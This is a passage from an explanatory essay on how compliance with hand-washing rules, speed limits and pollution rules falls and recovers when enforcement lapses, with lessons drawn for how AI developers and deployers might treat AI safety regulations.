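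The earlier drop, from 58% to 46%, mostly predates these problems. However, the researchers had no comparison ward. The system was also off for six months between the two periods, so the drop could have been sudden or gradual. They concluded that staff "fall back into old" routines, but these figures don't include the rate before the ward began trying to improve. One of the researchers works for the company that developed the sensors, and the company benefits if hospitals believe they must keep measuring.

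### Other hospitals

In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) compared electronic counts with visits from human auditors and found that an auditor's effect on hand-washing was temporary.

There is less evidence on whether compliance recovers when monitoring returns. A rehabilitation unit in Toronto used an electronic monitoring system three times, at six-month intervals. According to Becker's ASC Review, dispenser use rose when the system was in place and declined with continuous use of the system, but the decline ended when a new monitoring period began. This suggests that staff respond again when monitoring resumes, though the evidence comes from only one unit.

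### Families who kept washing

The best evidence for habit comes from a randomized experiment in rural West Bengal, India. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) gave families soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded the time of each use. Surveyors visited every two weeks to collect the data. One group of families did not know anyone was tracking them. Another received reports on their daily hand-washing. A third received the reports and also earned tickets for washing at dinnertime, and could exchange the tickets for household goods.

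Both the reports and the tickets made families wash more than families who had only a dispenser. Both effects persisted after the researchers withdrew the reports and tickets, according to VoxDev's *Getting into the habit* (2020). Hussam's registered plan, in *Handwashing and Habit Formation*, was to end the monitoring and rewards after three months and track the dispensers for a year. Because the researchers assigned families to groups at random, differences between the families are unlikely to explain the result.

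The researchers also tested whether people build habits deliberately. They told some families in advance that monitoring would begin later, and those families started washing more before it did. This fits a theory called rational addiction, in which doing something today makes it easier or more rewarding tomorrow. If $h$ is the strength of the habit a family has built up, it washes when

$$a + h + mf > c.$$

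When monitoring ends, $mf$ drops to zero but $h$ remains, so the family keeps washing as long as $a + h$ exceeds $c$. A family that expects monitoring later has a reason to start washing early, because a stronger habit will make washing easier once monitoring begins.

Some families may have kept washing partly because they suspected that someone was still checking. Surveyors were due to keep visiting every two weeks to ask about the children's health, and families who had received reports knew that their dispensers could record them.

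Several differences could explain why the habit lasted in these homes but not in the hospitals. The families had one fixed daily cue, dinner, while nurses have to remember to wash dozens of times a shift, often in a hurry. Parents were protecting their own children, who gained weight and height in every group that received a dispenser. The families had no boss whose loss of interest could suggest that washing no longer mattered. They also had no legal or professional duty to wash, so the experiment shows that monitoring can create a habit, but it doesn't show that people keep obeying a rule when enforcement stops.

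At least one hospital campaign also had a lasting effect. Becker's Hospital Review describes a 90-day campaign in which some employees could earn a bonus for better hand hygiene, while physicians faced peer pressure. The hospital put up a wall display naming physicians who washed well, and the chief nursing officer emailed praise or polite reminders. The employees who could earn a bonus improved more during the campaign but slipped afterwards, while the physicians improved more slowly and kept their gains. Because the hospital used a different method for each group, the results may reflect differences between physicians and other staff. But peer pressure may also have lasted because the physicians still worked with the same colleagues after the campaign and the bonus ended.

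## Speeding drivers, tickets and disabled cameras

Near Prague, drivers who received a speeding ticket broke the speed limit about a third less often afterwards, and the improvement lasted at least two years. But the cameras there kept working throughout. In France, protesters disabled more than half of the fixed cameras in the winter of 2018–19, and officials soon blamed this for a 17% rise in road deaths in a single month. Deaths over the whole of 2019 did not rise, though a lower speed limit may have hidden some of the effect.

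In most fields, researchers see only the people who get caught, so they struggle to separate a fine's effect on the person who pays it (specific deterrence) from its effect on everyone else (general deterrence). Some traffic cameras record every passing car. Researchers can use these records to isolate specific deterrence by comparing punished drivers with similar unpunished ones on the same roads. To study general deterrence, they need a change that affects everyone, such as higher penalties or broken cameras.

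### How a secret cutoff creates comparable groups

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses records from five speed-camera zones in Ricany, a commuter town outside Prague. The cameras time each car over several hundred meters and log its average speed. Between August 2014 and August 2018, they logged 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars.

The police sent a ticket only if a car's measured speed was at least 14 km/h above the limit. The fine was about $40, rising to about $85 at 23 km/h above the limit. The police never published the 14 km/h cutoff, so drivers could hardly aim for it, and the data show no cluster of cars just below it. Drivers just above and just below the cutoff had behaved almost identically, so it was practically chance which of them got a ticket. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design.

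The researchers took each car's highest speed over four months and then looked at how it was driven over roughly the next four. Not every later trip by a car above the cutoff followed a ticket, because some tickets arrived late and vehicles such as ambulances were exempt. The researchers corrected for this by calculating

$$\beta = \frac{\tau}{\delta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the difference in later speeding between cars just above and just below the cutoff, and $\delta$ is the difference in the share of their trips that followed a ticket. If the share of trips with speeding is 8 percentage points lower for cars above the cutoff, and the share that followed a ticket is 80 points higher, a ticket reduces speeding by 10 points.

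Both groups passed the same cameras and faced the same fines, so general deterrence affected them equally. A ticket also didn't make the next offense more expensive, because fines did not rise for repeat offenders, these tickets carried no license points, and insurers did not hear about them. A driver who already knew the risk would have had no reason to change, so the effect must come from what drivers learned by getting a ticket.

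### What drivers did after a ticket

Tickets cut the share of trips above the speed limit from about 30% to 20%. The share fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%. Most of the drivers who slowed down settled just below the legal limit rather than just below the higher cutoff at which police issued tickets. They had apparently learned that the police enforced the limit, but not how much speeding the police tolerated. If the police had published the cutoff, many drivers might have treated it as the real limit.

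The higher fine had no statistically clear extra effect, but this comparison covers only about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the lower cutoff, so it can't rule out a moderate one. In light traffic, where drivers can choose their speed more freely, the higher fine seemed to reduce speeding by another 8 points. Overall, though, the result agrees with the finding from crime research that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty.

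Dušek and Traxler followed ticketed cars to see how long the effect lasted. Speeding fell by about 7 points in the first week and soon settled about 10 points below its earlier level. The drivers of 4,291 cars that used these roads regularly showed no sign of returning to their old habits after two years. Some of them received a second ticket in that time, which may have helped keep their speeding down.

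These two years don't measure residual deterrence, because enforcement never stopped. The researchers suggest in a footnote that the visible, working cameras may have served as constant reminders. The study therefore shows that drivers don't forget a ticket while they keep passing cameras, but not what they would do if the cameras were disabled.

There is a little evidence about how ticketed drivers behave where no camera measures their speed. Two of the camera zones are separated by 1,080 unmonitored meters, and the time a car takes to get from one to the other gives its average speed in between. Ticketed drivers did not speed up on this stretch to make up for lost time, but the evidence that they slowed down is weak. Few cars took this route and it includes a traffic light, so the estimate is imprecise.

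Some drivers responded less to a ticket than others. About one in six ticketed cars got a second ticket, and these had slowed down only slightly after the first. Drivers of company cars also responded less than drivers of private cars in the first few weeks, perhaps because the ticket went to the company and took time to reach the driver.

### Higher penalties in Queensland

Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a change in penalties. On 1 July 2022, the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines. It also raised the penalty for driving 11 or 12 km/h above the limit from one demerit point to three. A driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose their license.

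The researchers compared drivers caught by fixed cameras in the 150 days before the change with those caught in the 150 days after it. In the 11–12 km/h band, the share who offended again within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8%. The share did not clearly change in the other bands, where fines rose but points did not.

This suggests that the points mattered more than the money, but doesn't prove it. The fine in the 11–12 km/h band more than doubled, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, while fines in the other bands studied rose by 41% to 68%. The result is also a less pure measure of specific deterrence than the Czech one, because demerit points bring drivers closer to losing their license and so give them a new reason to fear the next offense.

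Some car owners seem to have avoided the points instead of slowing down. An owner can name someone else as the driver, who then receives the fine and the points. Mobile cameras may photograph a car only from behind, which makes a false name hard to disprove. After the change, the share of mobile-camera fines that owners transferred rose by 30% to 60% in the 11–12 km/h band, but was still only a few percent. The records don't show which of these transfers were honest, and the jump at the date of the change was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.112). There was no such increase for fixed cameras, which photograph the driver's face. Some drivers probably looked for a way around enforcement, as the Chilean vendors did when they hid their fish.

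Gauriot and Wisniewska also checked for general deterrence, meaning whether the higher penalties slowed down drivers who had not been fined. If they did, the number of fines per active camera per day should have fallen. It did not change at fixed cameras, but these have warning signs, so they mostly catch people who ignore or overlook the signs. It fell at mobile cameras, where drivers may have slowed down or used apps to find the cameras, or the cameras may have operated for fewer hours. The researchers leave open whether there was general deterrence.

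Many drivers may not have known about the change, which was much harder to notice than a wrecked camera beside the road. In a survey a year later, two-thirds could not correctly identify the lowest speeding bracket.

### How France lost its cameras

The yellow vest protests began in France in mid-November 2018 over fuel taxes. Some protesters saw speed cameras as a way to take money from the poor, and many rural drivers resented that July's cut in the speed limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 km/h. Protesters spray-painted cameras, wrapped them in film or set them on fire. In Vaucluse, in the south, they disabled more than 90% of the cameras, according to The Truth About Cars' *Protesters Have Damaged or Destroyed a Majority of France's Speed Cameras* (2019).

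Mediapart's *Yellow vests knock out 60% of all speed cameras in France* reports that, according to the interior minister, protesters had vandalized almost 60% of the network. The Independent's *Gilets jaunes protesters 'destroy over half of speed cameras' in France* reports that in December, 250 of 3,275 cameras were beyond repair and another 1,500 no longer worked. The total of 3,275 probably includes red-light cameras, since official counts for 2018 list 2,499 fixed speed cameras and 763 red-light cameras.

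Drivers could see which cameras on their usual routes no longer worked, and they did not know when the cameras would be repaired. But oversight lapsed only partly, because the police still had about 900 mobile cameras and continued to stop drivers.

### The dispute over road deaths

In late March 2019 the French road-safety department blamed the damage to speed cameras for a rise in deaths. In February 253 people had died on the roads of mainland France, 37 more than in February 2018, according to Oman Observer's *‘Yellow vests’ blamed for spike in French road deaths* (2019). In *Why the yellow vests are accountable for over 100 deaths in France* (2019), the journalist John Lichfield counted more than 100 extra deaths since the destruction of the cameras began and called them victims of the yellow-vest movement.

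Opponents of speed cameras pointed to December, when many cameras were already out of action. *French Speed Camera Resistance Helped Lower Road Fatalities Nationwide*, an article on an anti-camera website, reports 292 deaths that month, the same as in December 2017. It also mentions a reported 268% increase in speeding at blinded cameras on roads with the new limit. The writer argued that drivers had sped up without dying more often.

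Neither month is good evidence. Even if the danger on the roads never changed, monthly deaths would vary by chance, and two months with about 235 expected deaths each would differ by 37 or more about one time in eleven. The equal totals for December are also consistent with a real rise or fall of about 16%.

The researcher Laurent Carnis told The Connexion that the destruction of cameras had "without doubt" made the roads more dangerous, but that other influences on accidents had to be considered too. For example, February 2019 was exceptionally sunny, which may have brought out more cyclists.

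However, the new speed limit weakens the critics' case, because it applied in December 2018 but not in December 2017. Deaths should therefore have fallen if nothing else had changed. The same is true of February, so the rise in deaths that month is more worrying than it looks.

The 268% increase, which means 3.7 times as much speeding, is hard to interpret. The article gives no source for it. It could come from the cameras themselves, since a painted camera may still measure speed even if it can't photograph a license plate. But if the figure compares December 2018 with the year before, part of the increase comes from the lower speed limit, because driving at 85 km/h was legal under the old one. Drivers also normally brake for a working camera, so the increase may have started from a very low level.

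### What the yearly figures show

France's road-safety observatory published the full results for 2019 in ONISR's *La sécurité routière en France* (2020).

| Type of road | Deaths in 2018 | Deaths in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside towns, except motorways | 2,016 | 1,944 | −3.6% |
| Motorways | 269 | 263 | −2.2% |
| In towns and villages | 963 | 1,037 | +7.7% |
| All of mainland France | 3,248 | 3,244 | −0.1% |

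The wave of deaths that officials feared did not come. If the first count for February was right, the other 11 months of 2019 together had about 41 fewer deaths than in 2018. The increase over the year was confined to towns, while only 3% of fixed speed cameras stand on municipal roads. (Some cameras on larger roads are also in towns.)

But the totals don't prove the destruction was harmless. The lower limit applied for only half of 2018 and for all of 2019, so deaths on rural roads should have fallen anyway. Total deaths had dropped by 200 in 2018, according to Cerema's *Bilan à 18 mois VMA80 quasi-déf 2019* (2020), but by only four in 2019.

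Emmanuel Barbe, the outgoing head of road safety, said the new limit had prevented 336 deaths in 18 months and would have prevented more without the vandalism (ETSC, *336 lives saved on French roads thanks to 80 km/h limits*, 2020). The drivers' lobby Ligue des conducteurs mocked this kind of explanation as a convenient excuse for disappointing results. Barbe may well be right about the vandalism. Researchers can't test that with national totals, but they could compare districts that lost nearly all their cameras, such as Vaucluse, with districts that lost few.

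Speed measurements are more informative than deaths. Starting in June 2018, permanent sensors at 40 points on rural roads recorded the speeds of 143 million vehicles. Cars slowed down as soon as the new limit took effect, and over the next 18 months they averaged 3.5 km/h less than before. ONISR cites a rule of thumb that a 1% change in average speed changes deaths on such roads by 4.6%. By that rule, faster driving could explain a 17% rise in deaths only if average speed had risen by about 3.7%, or roughly 3 km/h. That would have reversed most of the drop, and ONISR mentions no such rebound.

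The sensor data can't rule out a smaller effect from the broken cameras. In an earlier trial of the 80 km/h limit on 86 kilometers of road, speeds fell by 4.7 km/h, more than they later fell nationwide. The difference may be due to the large number of broken cameras, but drivers on the few trial roads may also have received more attention. Average speeds also don't show whether drivers sped up right beside the broken cameras.

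Ticket numbers are weak evidence of whether drivers sped more. Cameras caught 10.9% fewer speeding offenses in 2019, while the number caught by other means rose by 9.7%, according to ONISR. Fewer working cameras catch fewer speeders however people drive, much as missed smokestack tests made US pollution records look cleaner in 2020. The increase in other tickets could mean more speeding or more police checks.

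Between 2002 and 2005, as France introduced automatic cameras, average speeds on roads with a 90 km/h limit fell from 92 to 85 km/h, and deaths on two-way rural roads fell by 37%. Speeds and deaths did not rise by comparable amounts in 2019. Habit could explain this, but so could the mobile cameras, the police, the lower limit and the expectation that the fixed cameras would soon be back.

### After the repairs

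Crews began repairing cameras in early 2019, but the official count for that year was still only 2,137 fixed speed cameras, 14% fewer than in 2018. Road deaths then fell by 21% in 2020, according to Le Journal du Gers' *2020 moins d'accidents moins de blessés moins de morts sur nos routes*. The pandemic kept people at home that year, so the fall can't be credited to the repaired cameras. In *Un bilan 2020 de la sécurité routière singulier*, an interview with Romero, Barbe's successor Marie Gautier-Melleray attributed the improvement largely to the health crisis and the drop in traffic.

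*Le bilan définitif de l’accidentalité routière en 2022* (2023), in Le Journal du Gers, reports that road deaths in 2022 were again close to their level before the pandemic. The French figures can't show how quickly drivers respond when cameras return, because the pandemic had changed how people traveled and accidents involving electric scooters and similar vehicles had risen sharply. These changes could have hidden a fall in deaths after the cameras returned, even if the broken cameras had caused many deaths in 2019.

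### How much tickets alone could achieve in a lapse

Even if ticketed drivers stayed careful throughout a lapse, there may be too few of them to make much difference. In Ricany, only 48,422 of the 1.3 million cars ever received a ticket. These cars were driven more often than the others but made only about 16% of all trips. If a ticket reduced a car's speeding rate by 10 percentage points, tickets lowered the overall share of speeding trips by less than 2 points. The true effect may be a little larger, because a ticketed driver who slows down also slows the cars behind.

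Before the cameras, about 30% of cars in the town were speeding. Afterwards, drivers exceeded the limit on about 14% of trips through the camera zones. The figures may not be fully comparable, since the town may have measured speeds differently or in other places in 2013. But if most of the 16-point drop is real, tickets explain only a small part of it. The rest probably came from drivers who slowed down because they saw or heard about the cameras. Those drivers would have the least reason to keep driving slowly past a camera that was visibly broken.

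Nobody has measured how long ticketed drivers keep driving more slowly once they know that enforcement has stopped. A town with cameras like Ricany's could test this by announcing a pause in ticketing while still recording speeds. Researchers could then compare cars once recorded just above the ticketing cutoff with cars recorded just below it.

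## How fast compliance falls, what persists and how fast it returns

In the best-measured cases, compliance began to fall within days or weeks of a visible lapse. Researchers know far less about how fast it returns. The table compares the eight cases, with China and Chile in separate rows. It adds a recent lapse in Ontario, Canada, where the provincial government banned speed cameras in November 2025 and cities kept measuring speeds. An empty cell means nobody measured that point.

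| Case | What lapsed | Who could see it | How researchers measured behavior | Size and speed of the fall | What persisted | Recovery | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summaries | Penalties, for the first year | Everyone, including the end date | Searches for published summaries | | Some small and open developers published anyway | Summaries found rose from 5 to 39 between January and August 2026 | Fair for the counts, weak for the cause |
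| New York bias audits | Enforcement, weak from the start | Employers who followed the city's statements | Searches of employers' websites | | Some employers renewed their audits | | Weak |
| US pledges and California's SB 53 | Federal oversight in 2025; no known fines under the state law | Everyone | Companies' documents and press reports | | | | Very weak |
| US coal plants, 2018–19 | Most federal inspections, for 30 days | Plant owners and the press | Satellite readings of haze | Haze up 15–20%, almost at once | Control of two gases with continuous sensors | Back to normal, at once or within weeks | Fairly good, but only one winter |
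| EPA waiver, 2020 | Penalties for missed tests and reports, for over five months | Everyone | Air monitors and counts of tests | Fine particles up about 12% in industrial counties and smokestack tests down 40%, within weeks | | | Fair to weak, because of the pandemic |
| Chinese power plants | Extra inspections, after about a month | Plant managers | Hourly air monitors | Improvement gone within roughly two to eight months | Lower pollution at some plants without scrubbers | | Fairly good, though other studies disagree |
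| Chilean fish markets | Inspections between scheduled visits | Vendors who had learned the schedule | Mystery shoppers | Scheduled visits had no clear effect; surprise visits cut sales by 19 points | | | Good design, imprecise estimates |
| US hospitals | Badges that identified staff | Staff | Soap dispenser counts | Back to the old level or below | | In one Toronto unit, the decline stopped when monitoring resumed | Fair, from 9 to 12 units |
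| French roads | More than half of the fixed cameras | Drivers | Speed sensors and deaths | No clear effect | Most of the drop in speed from a new limit | | Weak |
| Ontario roads | All municipal speed cameras | Drivers | Roadside speed measurements | Speeds up, within a week in one city | | | Fair, but preliminary |

### What happened when Ontario banned speed cameras

Ontario's ban on speed cameras is a cleaner test than the wrecked cameras in France, because the speed limits stayed in force and drivers had little reason to expect the cameras back soon.

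The City of Toronto compared speeds at 104 sites before and after its cameras stopped on 14 November 2025. The speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. The number of drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by 380%, according to CP24's *Why speed bumps won't solve speeding on major Toronto roads* (2026). While the cameras worked, only 2.0% of vehicles exceeded the limit by even 11 km/h, so the share going at least 16 km/h over was probably still below 10% after the rise.

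In Brampton, another Ontario city, the change appeared in the first week, according to *Feeling the need for speed* in the Fort Frances Times. Ottawa's drivers had much longer to form a habit of obeying the limit. Global News reports that the share who did so at the city's first camera sites climbed from 16% to 87% over four years. Five months after the cameras stopped, more drivers were speeding in the school zones that used to have them. These figures are all before-and-after comparisons, so weather or traffic may explain part of the rise.

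The town of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned off its cameras on 21 April 2014 but left the sensors running. Speeding "began to increase immediately", according to a report by the camera company Redflex, quoted in Claims Journal (2014). Redflex was losing the contract, so it had a reason to stress bad news. Toronto, which had judged its own cameras effective, isn't neutral either, but self-interest alone is unlikely to explain the same result in so many places.

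There is much less evidence on recovery, partly because Ontario's cameras are still off. Only the coal study followed the same firms before, during and after a lapse in well-established enforcement. Its result may overstate how fast compliance would return in other industries, because a plant can turn a precipitator back up very quickly. A firm that had dismissed its compliance staff would need much longer.

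### Why some lapses did more damage than others

Four features account for most of the differences between the cases: whether compliance is an ongoing expense or one the firm has already paid, whether measurement continues automatically, how long the lapse lasts and how certain it is, and whether the regulator has ever punished anyone. Only the Chilean experiment varied one of these on purpose, by letting some vendors learn the inspection schedule. The rest of the explanation comes from comparing cases that also differ in other ways.

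People and firms can quickly stop complying only when compliance requires continued action, such as running a precipitator, washing their hands or driving slowly. Compliance fell in all of these cases once the pressure eased. Some Chinese plants that had no scrubber to switch off stayed cleaner.

But firms partly choose which kind of cost they face. Karplus and Wu (2019) suggest that firms consider how long the pressure will last when choosing between a cheap temporary measure and a more expensive lasting one. Plants that expected a short crackdown chose temporary measures. A developer that doubts the EU will keep enforcing its rules might likewise write each training-content summary by hand rather than pay for a system that records where all its data came from.

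Automatic measurement did not reliably protect compliance. During the 2018–19 furlough, the two gases that sensors track didn't detectably rise, and Penn State notes that the EPA has monitored and enforced the limits on them continuously since 1995. But in China, pollution returned even though the air monitors kept running. Compliance also fell in the US hospitals, on the Danish ward and in Oak Ridge while sensors kept counting. The results probably differ because the recordings had different consequences. A US coal plant needs a permit for every ton the sensors record, but Oak Ridge's drivers weren't charged for what the sensors recorded.

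The length of a lapse matters because stopping and restarting can be expensive. If a firm saves $s$ a day by not complying, expects the lapse to last $T$ days and would pay $k$ to stop and later restart, it gains from stopping only if

$$sT > k.$$

For a precipitator, $k$ is close to zero, so even a month of noncompliance was worthwhile. Suppose instead that a developer could save €10,000 a day by dismissing its safety testers but would need €2 million to pay them off and later rebuild the team. It would break even after 200 days, so a 30-day shutdown wouldn't tempt it, but a year without penalties, like the EU's, could.

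Firms rarely know $T$, and their beliefs about it seem to matter a lot. French drivers could expect crews to repair the cameras, while drivers in Ontario knew that the province had banned speed cameras. Chinese plants that were unsure whether city officials had become stricter stayed clean longer than plants that outranked those officials.

Past punishment is the hardest feature to assess. Ticketed drivers near Prague kept driving more slowly, but the cameras there were still working. Haze around US coal plants rose despite decades of EPA enforcement. Fear of punishment may have partly worn off beforehand, since the EPA's enforcement staff shrank by more than 20% and its inspections by a third between 2007 and 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues. Threats also become less effective if nobody carries them out. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to punish delinquent nurses that worked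 at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials had undermined it.

No developer or deployer is known to have paid a fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, New York's audit law or SB 53. Any compliance with these rules must therefore come from fear of future penalties or from other motives.

### Why one conviction can deter for a while

Residual deterrence is puzzling in theory because a regulator that has just caught someone has little reason to keep inspecting while everyone else is behaving, and firms should expect inspections to stop. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, explain it by the cost of starting inspections. Before a regulator can inspect a new industry or look for a new offense, it has to hire specialists and do research. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, had to set up a forensics laboratory before it could pursue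 large companies over privacy. Once a regulator has paid for this, it would rather keep inspecting than stop and pay again later.

In the one-period version of their model, the regulator gains $y$ from a conviction, pays $i$ for an inspection and pays an extra $S$ if it wasn't inspecting before. Firms offend just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost. The share that offends is

$$\frac{i+S}{y}\ \text{if firms think the regulator was idle, and}\quad \frac{i}{y}\ \text{if they think it was already inspecting.}$$

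With invented values of 10 for a conviction, 1 for an inspection and 3 for starting up, 40% of firms offend when they think the regulator was idle and 10% when they think it was already at work. Firms learn from a conviction that the regulator is at work. If no further conviction follows, they gradually begin to suspect that inspections have stopped, and offending climbs back to its old level. Dilmé and Garrett show that this temporary drop in offending does not occur without the start-up cost.

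By this reasoning, even a small first fine under the AI Act would deter other developers, because it would show that the AI Office now has the staff and methods to build a case. The effect would fade unless more cases followed.

However, Dilmé and Garrett's main model assumes a regulator that wants convictions. If the regulator cares only about preventing offenses, other outcomes are possible, including one in which the regulator never inspects and firms never fear it. The European Commission prefers dialogue to formal proceedings, so its incentives may be closer to those of the second regulator.

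### What firms infer from silence

Coal plant owners could read about the furlough in the newspaper, but a developer or employer often just hears nothing from the regulator and has to guess whether it is unlucky, uninterested or unable to act.

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that deals repeatedly with the same inspector but doesn't know whether the inspector is weak or capable. A weak inspector rarely completes an audit, whatever happens. A capable one succeeds more often and can choose to try harder, though some of its attempts still fail. Each missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is weak. After enough missed audits, the firm starts breaking the rules, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

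A simplified example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a firm starts with a 20% belief that the inspector is weak. A weak inspector has a 5% chance of completing an audit in each period, and a capable one has a 30% chance. After $n$ missed audits in a row, the odds that the inspector is weak are

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{n}.$$

| What the firm has seen | Belief that the inspector is weak | Expected chance of an audit next time |
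|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 25% |
| 5 missed audits | 54% | 17% |
| 10 missed audits | 84% | 9% |
| 10 missed audits, then a completed one | 47% | 18% |

If the firm complies only while it expects at least a 15% chance of an audit, it stops after the sixth missed audit. A capable inspector has a one-in-six chance of missing five in a row through bad luck alone. But a single completed audit offsets about six missed ones, so in the example, an audit after ten misses raises the expected chance back above 15% and the firm complies again. This happens even if the inspector finds nothing wrong, because the audit shows that the inspector can carry one out.

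A firm's expectation of being audited falls less during a silence when weak and capable inspectors differ less. Suppose a weak inspector completed audits 15% of the time and a capable one 27.5%. The firm would start with the same 25% expectation, but after ten missed audits it would still expect a 21% chance of an audit, instead of 9% with the wider gap. Lukyanov proves that if two systems have the same average audit rate at full effort, the expected rate stays higher in the one with the smaller gap between inspectors, as long as capable inspectors do their best during the silence.

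The model is theoretical and uses no data, and real firms may take much longer to lose their fear. In Lukyanov's numerical example, the proof guarantees a violation only after 61 missed audits in a row when both sides are impatient, and after 9,892 when they care a great deal about the future, though the firm may violate much sooner. The model also assumes that a detected violation ends the relationship, as losing a license would, whereas a developer that pays a fine normally stays in business.

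New regulators probably lose credibility faster than old ones. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a fish vendor who has seen $Y$ visits in $n$ days estimates the daily chance of a visit as

$$\frac{\alpha_0+Y}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1+n},$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ describe what the vendor believed at the start. A vendor whose belief is as firm as if it came from one visit in five days ($\alpha_0=1$, $\alpha_1=4$) expects a 20% chance. After ten days without a visit, the estimate falls to 7%. If the same 20% is as firm as if it came from ten visits in 50 days, it falls only to 17%. The regulators that enforce AI rules have almost no record, so a few quiet months should count heavily against them.

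Firms can learn from each other's audits only if they hear about them. The European Commission's letters to more than 30 developers were evidence of a capable regulator, and the rest of the industry learned of them from press reports. But California's Attorney General will neither confirm nor deny an investigation under SB 53, so other developers can't tell whether OpenAI was investigated and cleared or never investigated.

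Publishing everything could also weaken deterrence. Che and colleagues find that a regulator's data on past violations adds deterrence only while firms can't see it. They also find that the regulator gains nothing from the data if it inspects only where violations currently seem likely, because it stops learning about other firms. New York's review had a similar limitation, since all 32 companies it covered had published audits. A regulator might do best to announce that it has completed an audit without disclosing how it chooses the next target, though neither model tests that combination.

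### Which AI duties would slip first

Nobody has measured how AI duties fare when established enforcement stops. The same features still suggest which duties are most at risk.

| Duty | What it costs to keep complying | Can outsiders notice a lapse? | Closest measured case | Likely result of a visible lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Some work, and disclosure, for each new model | Yes, if a document is missing; rarely, if it is wrong | EU training-content summaries | Old documents stay online; new ones come late or say less |
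| Tests before release | Staff, computing power and time for each model | Only from what the developer reports | US smokestack tests in 2020 | Shorter tests before the developer skips any |
| Incident reports | A constant search for incidents, plus legal risk | Only if a victim or an employee speaks up | US spill reports in 2020 | An early fall that looks like improvement |
| Security measures | Partly paid for already, partly constant watching | Hardly ever before a breach | US coal plants' precipitators | Equipment stays in place; attention slips |
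| Human oversight by deployers | Staff time for every decision | Hardly ever | Hospital hand-washing | A gradual decline, even if the software keeps logs |

Developers will probably comply best with rules that require them to publish documents, but the quality of those documents may fall. Chilean vendors took hake off display but kept selling it from a cooler. A developer could similarly publish a summary that passes a quick check but contains no useful information.

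Tests before release are more vulnerable because they take time when a developer has the least of it. A developer that skips them also can't make them up after releasing the model.

Incident reports are unreliable because finding incidents costs money, reporting them can lead to lawsuits, and a developer can report fewer by searching less. Victims such as Hugging Face can expose unreported incidents only if they notice the attack.

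Developers have their own reason to protect their models, because a thief could copy their most valuable product. That gives them a strong incentive to keep intruders out, but a weaker one to watch what their own agents are doing on someone else's servers.

Human oversight by deployers most resembles hand-washing. A recruiter who is supposed to check applicants rejected by software repeats a small, dull task under time pressure and almost never learns of a mistake. On the Danish ward, hand-washing fell after managers stopped discussing the results, even though the sensors stayed on. An employer that keeps its logs but never discusses them with its recruiters would probably see a similar drop in checking.

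### Where the comparison breaks down

The direction of these effects may carry over to AI, but their sizes don't. The coal study averaged results across 204 plants, so any one manager hardly affected them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so one chief executive's decision can change the result for the whole industry. With so few companies, statistical tests are also nearly useless. But the regulator's work is easier, because officials can deal with each company individually instead of spreading their visits over hundreds of sites.

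The timing of a lapse also matters more for AI developers than for coal plants, because a plant's output is steady while developers release new models every few months. A 30-day lapse might fall between two releases and do no harm, or it might cover the last weeks of testing for a major one. A plant's extra pollution stops when it turns its precipitator back up, but a model released without proper tests stays in use after the regulator returns. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

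Many AI duties are too vague for compliance to drop sharply. Drivers near Prague slowed to just below the posted speed limit, but SB 53 tells developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, and OpenAI and the Midas Project already disagree about what one of these frameworks requires. A developer can cut its effort a long way before anyone can prove a violation. Coal plant operators could do the same, but satellites could still detect the change. Outsiders have no comparable measure of how carefully a company tests a model.

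### Would AI developers do better than coal plants?

AI developers may comply better than coal plants did because many people are watching them, whereas nobody saw a coal plant turn down its precipitator. Researchers in Dublin list missing training-content summaries by model, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a violation five weeks after SB 53 took effect. But public attention may have less effect without a regulator to back it. Karplus and Wu found that Chinese plants that drew complaints from residents cut pollution more than others during the inspections and then returned to their old levels faster.

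Developers' staff may also care about safety for its own sake, and they can refuse to cut a test short, or tell the press if one is. A coal plant's operators probably feel less strongly about particles. But hospitals give a reason not to rely on staff caring. Before the badges, caregivers usually didn't wash their hands when they should have, even though they knew why it mattered. UCLA Anderson Review cites official estimates of more than 700,000 infections linked to care in US acute care hospitals in 2011, and about 10% of the infected patients died during their stay.

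A nurse rarely learns which missed handwashing infected which patient, and an engineer who shortens a test rarely learns what the full test would have revealed. Values probably protect better against deliberate, obvious violations than against small omissions under pressure. They may also work best alongside monitoring, since Staats and colleagues found that hospital units with stronger norms gained more from the monitoring badges.

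When monitoring lapses, AI developers might comply less than coal plants do, partly because they have more money at stake. Delaying a major AI model by a week could easily cost its developer millions of dollars, far more than a coal plant saves by turning down its precipitator for a week, and a rival might win over customers in the meantime. Also, no AI developer has yet been fined under AI safety rules.

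Most of the reasons for optimism depend on somebody noticing violations. They are fairly convincing for published documents, where AI developers may well do better than coal plants did. But developers and deployers often have more to gain from cutting corners, and less chance of being caught, on how deeply they test, how hard they search for incidents and how carefully people check an AI system's decisions. In those areas, compliance would probably fall further than the 15% to 20% rise in haze suggests.
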